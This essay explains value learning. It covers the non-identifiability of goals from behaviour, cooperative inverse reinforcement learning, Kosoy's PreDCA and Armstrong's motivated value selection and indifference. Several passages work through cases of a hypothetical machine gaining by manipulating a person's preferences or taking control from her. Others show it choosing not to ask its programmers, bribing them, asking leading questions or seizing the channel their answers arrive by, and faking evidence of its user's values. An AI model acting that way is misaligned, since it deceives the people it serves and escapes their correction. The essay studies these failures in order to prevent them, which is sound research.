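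In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed watching the agent in many environments. In the example of the two machines, an observer who sees the agent before and after the repair can tell the first reward from the second. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, seeing optimal behaviour under every possible set of probabilities would remove all the ambiguity except the harmless choice of scale and zero point. But this works only if the agent is optimal. The anti-rational Ruth acts the same as the rational one in every environment, so watching her in more of them doesn't help the observer rule out that she is anti-rational.

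### Assuming something about people

People infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine could use the same assumptions. Even the modest assumption that people usually do better than chance by their own standards would rule out the anti-rational Ruth.

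Observing an agent's choices is not enough to find its real goal if the observer misjudges the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose Ruth is trying to give up doughnuts but takes one instead of an apple on 90 of 100 days. An observer who assumes the softmax rule with β = 1 will conclude that a doughnut's utility to her is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than an apple's. The softmax rule allows for random mistakes, but Ruth always errs toward the doughnut, so watching for another 100 days will only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

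Researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a short way ahead or to give in to immediate rewards. This method can identify Ruth's problem if she also refuses to keep doughnuts in the house, since a person who simply loved them would have no reason to do that. But it works only for biases the researchers thought to include. An observer can also be wrong about what the options were. If there were no apples that day, the observer can't learn how Ruth feels about apples from her choice of a doughnut. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about the options can be catastrophic in some cases.

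A machine could try to learn people's biases from data instead. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods that learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, this approach had significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from behaviour alone brings back the problem of the three explanations.

Even a good model of Ruth's choices may leave out much of what she values. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about far more than their actions can show. Ruth may care what happens to a rainforest that none of her choices has ever affected. De Font-Reaulx proposes that a machine should infer such values from her other values, because human values have a rational structure. Someone who values a rainforest for its wildlife probably values coral reefs too. This method could extend the machine's mistakes to new cases as easily as its correct inferences.

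Some people doubt that there is a utility function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions leave out the possibility that some human values can't be compared on one scale. If Ruth has no fixed rate for trading friendship against health, a method that always returns numbers will still assign her one.

### A machine that asks

In the methods described so far, the machine watches a person who ignores it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of assistance game in which the person and the machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach the machine and the machine a reason to ask questions.

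Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to Ruth wanting a doughnut and 40% to her wanting an apple. The right snack has a utility of 10 and the wrong one 0. Bringing a doughnut without asking has an expected utility of 6. If interrupting her to ask reduces utility by 1, and she answers correctly, asking has an expected utility of 9, so the machine asks. It would stop asking once it assigned more than 90% probability to one snack, even if she wanted the other.

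Ruth's answer is also behaviour, so the machine must still assume something about how her words relate to her goals. "A doughnut, please" could come from someone who wants a doughnut, or from someone who wants an apple and always asks for what she doesn't want. An assumption about her words may be safer than one about her actions, since Ruth can say that she is trying to give up doughnuts while she is eating one. But she can also be wrong about herself, or answer differently depending on how the machine words the question.

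A machine can also serve a person's reward function without leaving the person in charge. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences should not always obey. Armstrong and Mindermann describe "the darker side of that argument", which is that such a robot would take control away from the person. If the machine is sure that Ruth wants to be healthy, it can increase her reward by changing her into someone who never eats doughnuts.

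Even a perfectly rational person might not be safe from such interference. Suppose the machine expects to achieve 50 out of 100 by Ruth's reward function if it leaves her alone. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. It gives a 1% probability to the idea that whatever she wants after the manipulation is what she truly values, in which case the result would be worth 100. Otherwise the manipulation does little harm, and the result is worth 49.8. The expected value of manipulating her is then:

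(0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 49.8) = 50.3

This is more than 50, so the machine manipulates her. The planner-reward approach can at least describe Ruth as now following a policy that is bad by her original reward function. But Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the approach doesn't yet include any concept of self-determination that would count against the machine's plan.

### Reading the agent's program

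An observer who can see how an agent reaches its decisions has more evidence about its goals than the agent's policy alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that would lose only if he held the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

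Her program could reveal which goal she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than half. But this works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program refer to. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no variable names.

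The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a general way to read a utility function from a program. *PreDCA*, another writer's overview of the proposal, describes a machine that would identify its user, work out the user's utility function, and choose policies that maximise it. Each candidate function U gets a weight:

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent does)

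K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The weight is therefore high if U is simple and the agent pursues it much better than chance would explain.

Suppose Ruth makes 20 choices between two snacks and takes the healthier one every time. A random policy would do as well about once in a million (2²⁰) tries. If "take the healthier snack" needs 8 bits, its weight is 2⁻⁸ × 2²⁰ = 4,096. A reward of zero gets no credit for explaining her behaviour, because every policy does equally well by it, so its weight is about 1 if it needs almost no bits. The reversed goal gets no credit either, because every random policy does at least as well by it as Ruth does. A goal that lists her 20 choices needs about 20 bits, so its weight is also about 1. The formula therefore gives all three useless explanations much less weight than "take the healthier snack".

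It does this by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want. If Ruth takes the healthier snack 15 times and gives in to a doughnut the other 5, a random policy would do at least as well by the healthy goal about 2% of the time, and the weight of that goal falls to about 0.2. The goal "Take the healthier snack unless there is a doughnut" might need 12 bits, but it fits all 20 choices and has a weight of 256, so the formula treats her weakness as one of her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to Kosoy's proposal, but the proposal states its assumption about rationality precisely enough for others to examine.

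The machine must also find Ruth before it can examine her program. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a theory in which a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which programs the physical universe is running. The machine would use this to look for agents that were precursors to it, then select a group likely to include its user. One of Kosoy's main concerns is that the definition of a precursor may have gaps. If the machine uses only the values its user had before the machine existed, it can't change those values, but it might still be able to destroy or fake evidence of them.

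### A reason to influence the answer

A machine that learns its values while it acts already has some values, and these can give it a reason to interfere with what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. A machine that learns by asking questions could choose people likely to give the answer it prefers, or wait until people are tired before asking them. It could also ask leading questions, bribe people, or take over the channel through which the answers arrive.

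Armstrong describes a machine that does not know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, an example he takes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. The machine gives each possibility a probability of 50%, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and will then value only what they tell it to.

Suppose the machine judges its future actions by its present values, under which each cake or death is worth half a point. If it asks, it expects to end up baking one cake half the time and causing three deaths half the time:

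Ask: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1

Don't ask: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

The machine kills three people without asking because it mistakenly uses its present values to judge what it would do after learning better ones. If it judged each result by the values it would have by then, asking would be worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2, and it would ask.

This correction is not enough if the machine can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would still lead to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the machine avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would have an incentive to ask.

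Armstrong's solution is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a, the machine's present probability that u is correct must equal the probability it expects to have after taking a:

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct)

A machine that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is the right answer, and can't gain by staying ignorant. It can still learn, because an answer it can't predict may move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

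The rule must also hold given any fact the machine might learn. Suppose one of the two options is easy and can be done three times, the other is hard and can be done only once, and the machine will find out which is which before it acts. If it expects to hear that "the right option is the hard one", the average probability of cake stays at 0.5, but asking would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid asking. Armstrong found no clear way to build a machine that obeys the full rule.

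He offers a cruder method that makes the machine indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to v, its new utility function becomes:

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch) + C

C carries over any earlier adjustments. Suppose the machine expects to score 100 if it keeps u, and 40 as measured by v if it switches. Switching also adds a credit of 60, so the machine expects 100 either way and has no reason to cause or prevent the change. Armstrong defines what would have happened without the switch by adding a random event with a tiny chance of blocking it.

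Indifference also causes problems. A machine that wants paperclips today and will value forests tomorrow would burn down a forest today for one extra paperclip, since it gives no weight to what it will value later. It might let the equipment that updates its values break down, or build other machines that lack it. And because it doesn't care whether it learns, it won't look for evidence that its present values are wrong.
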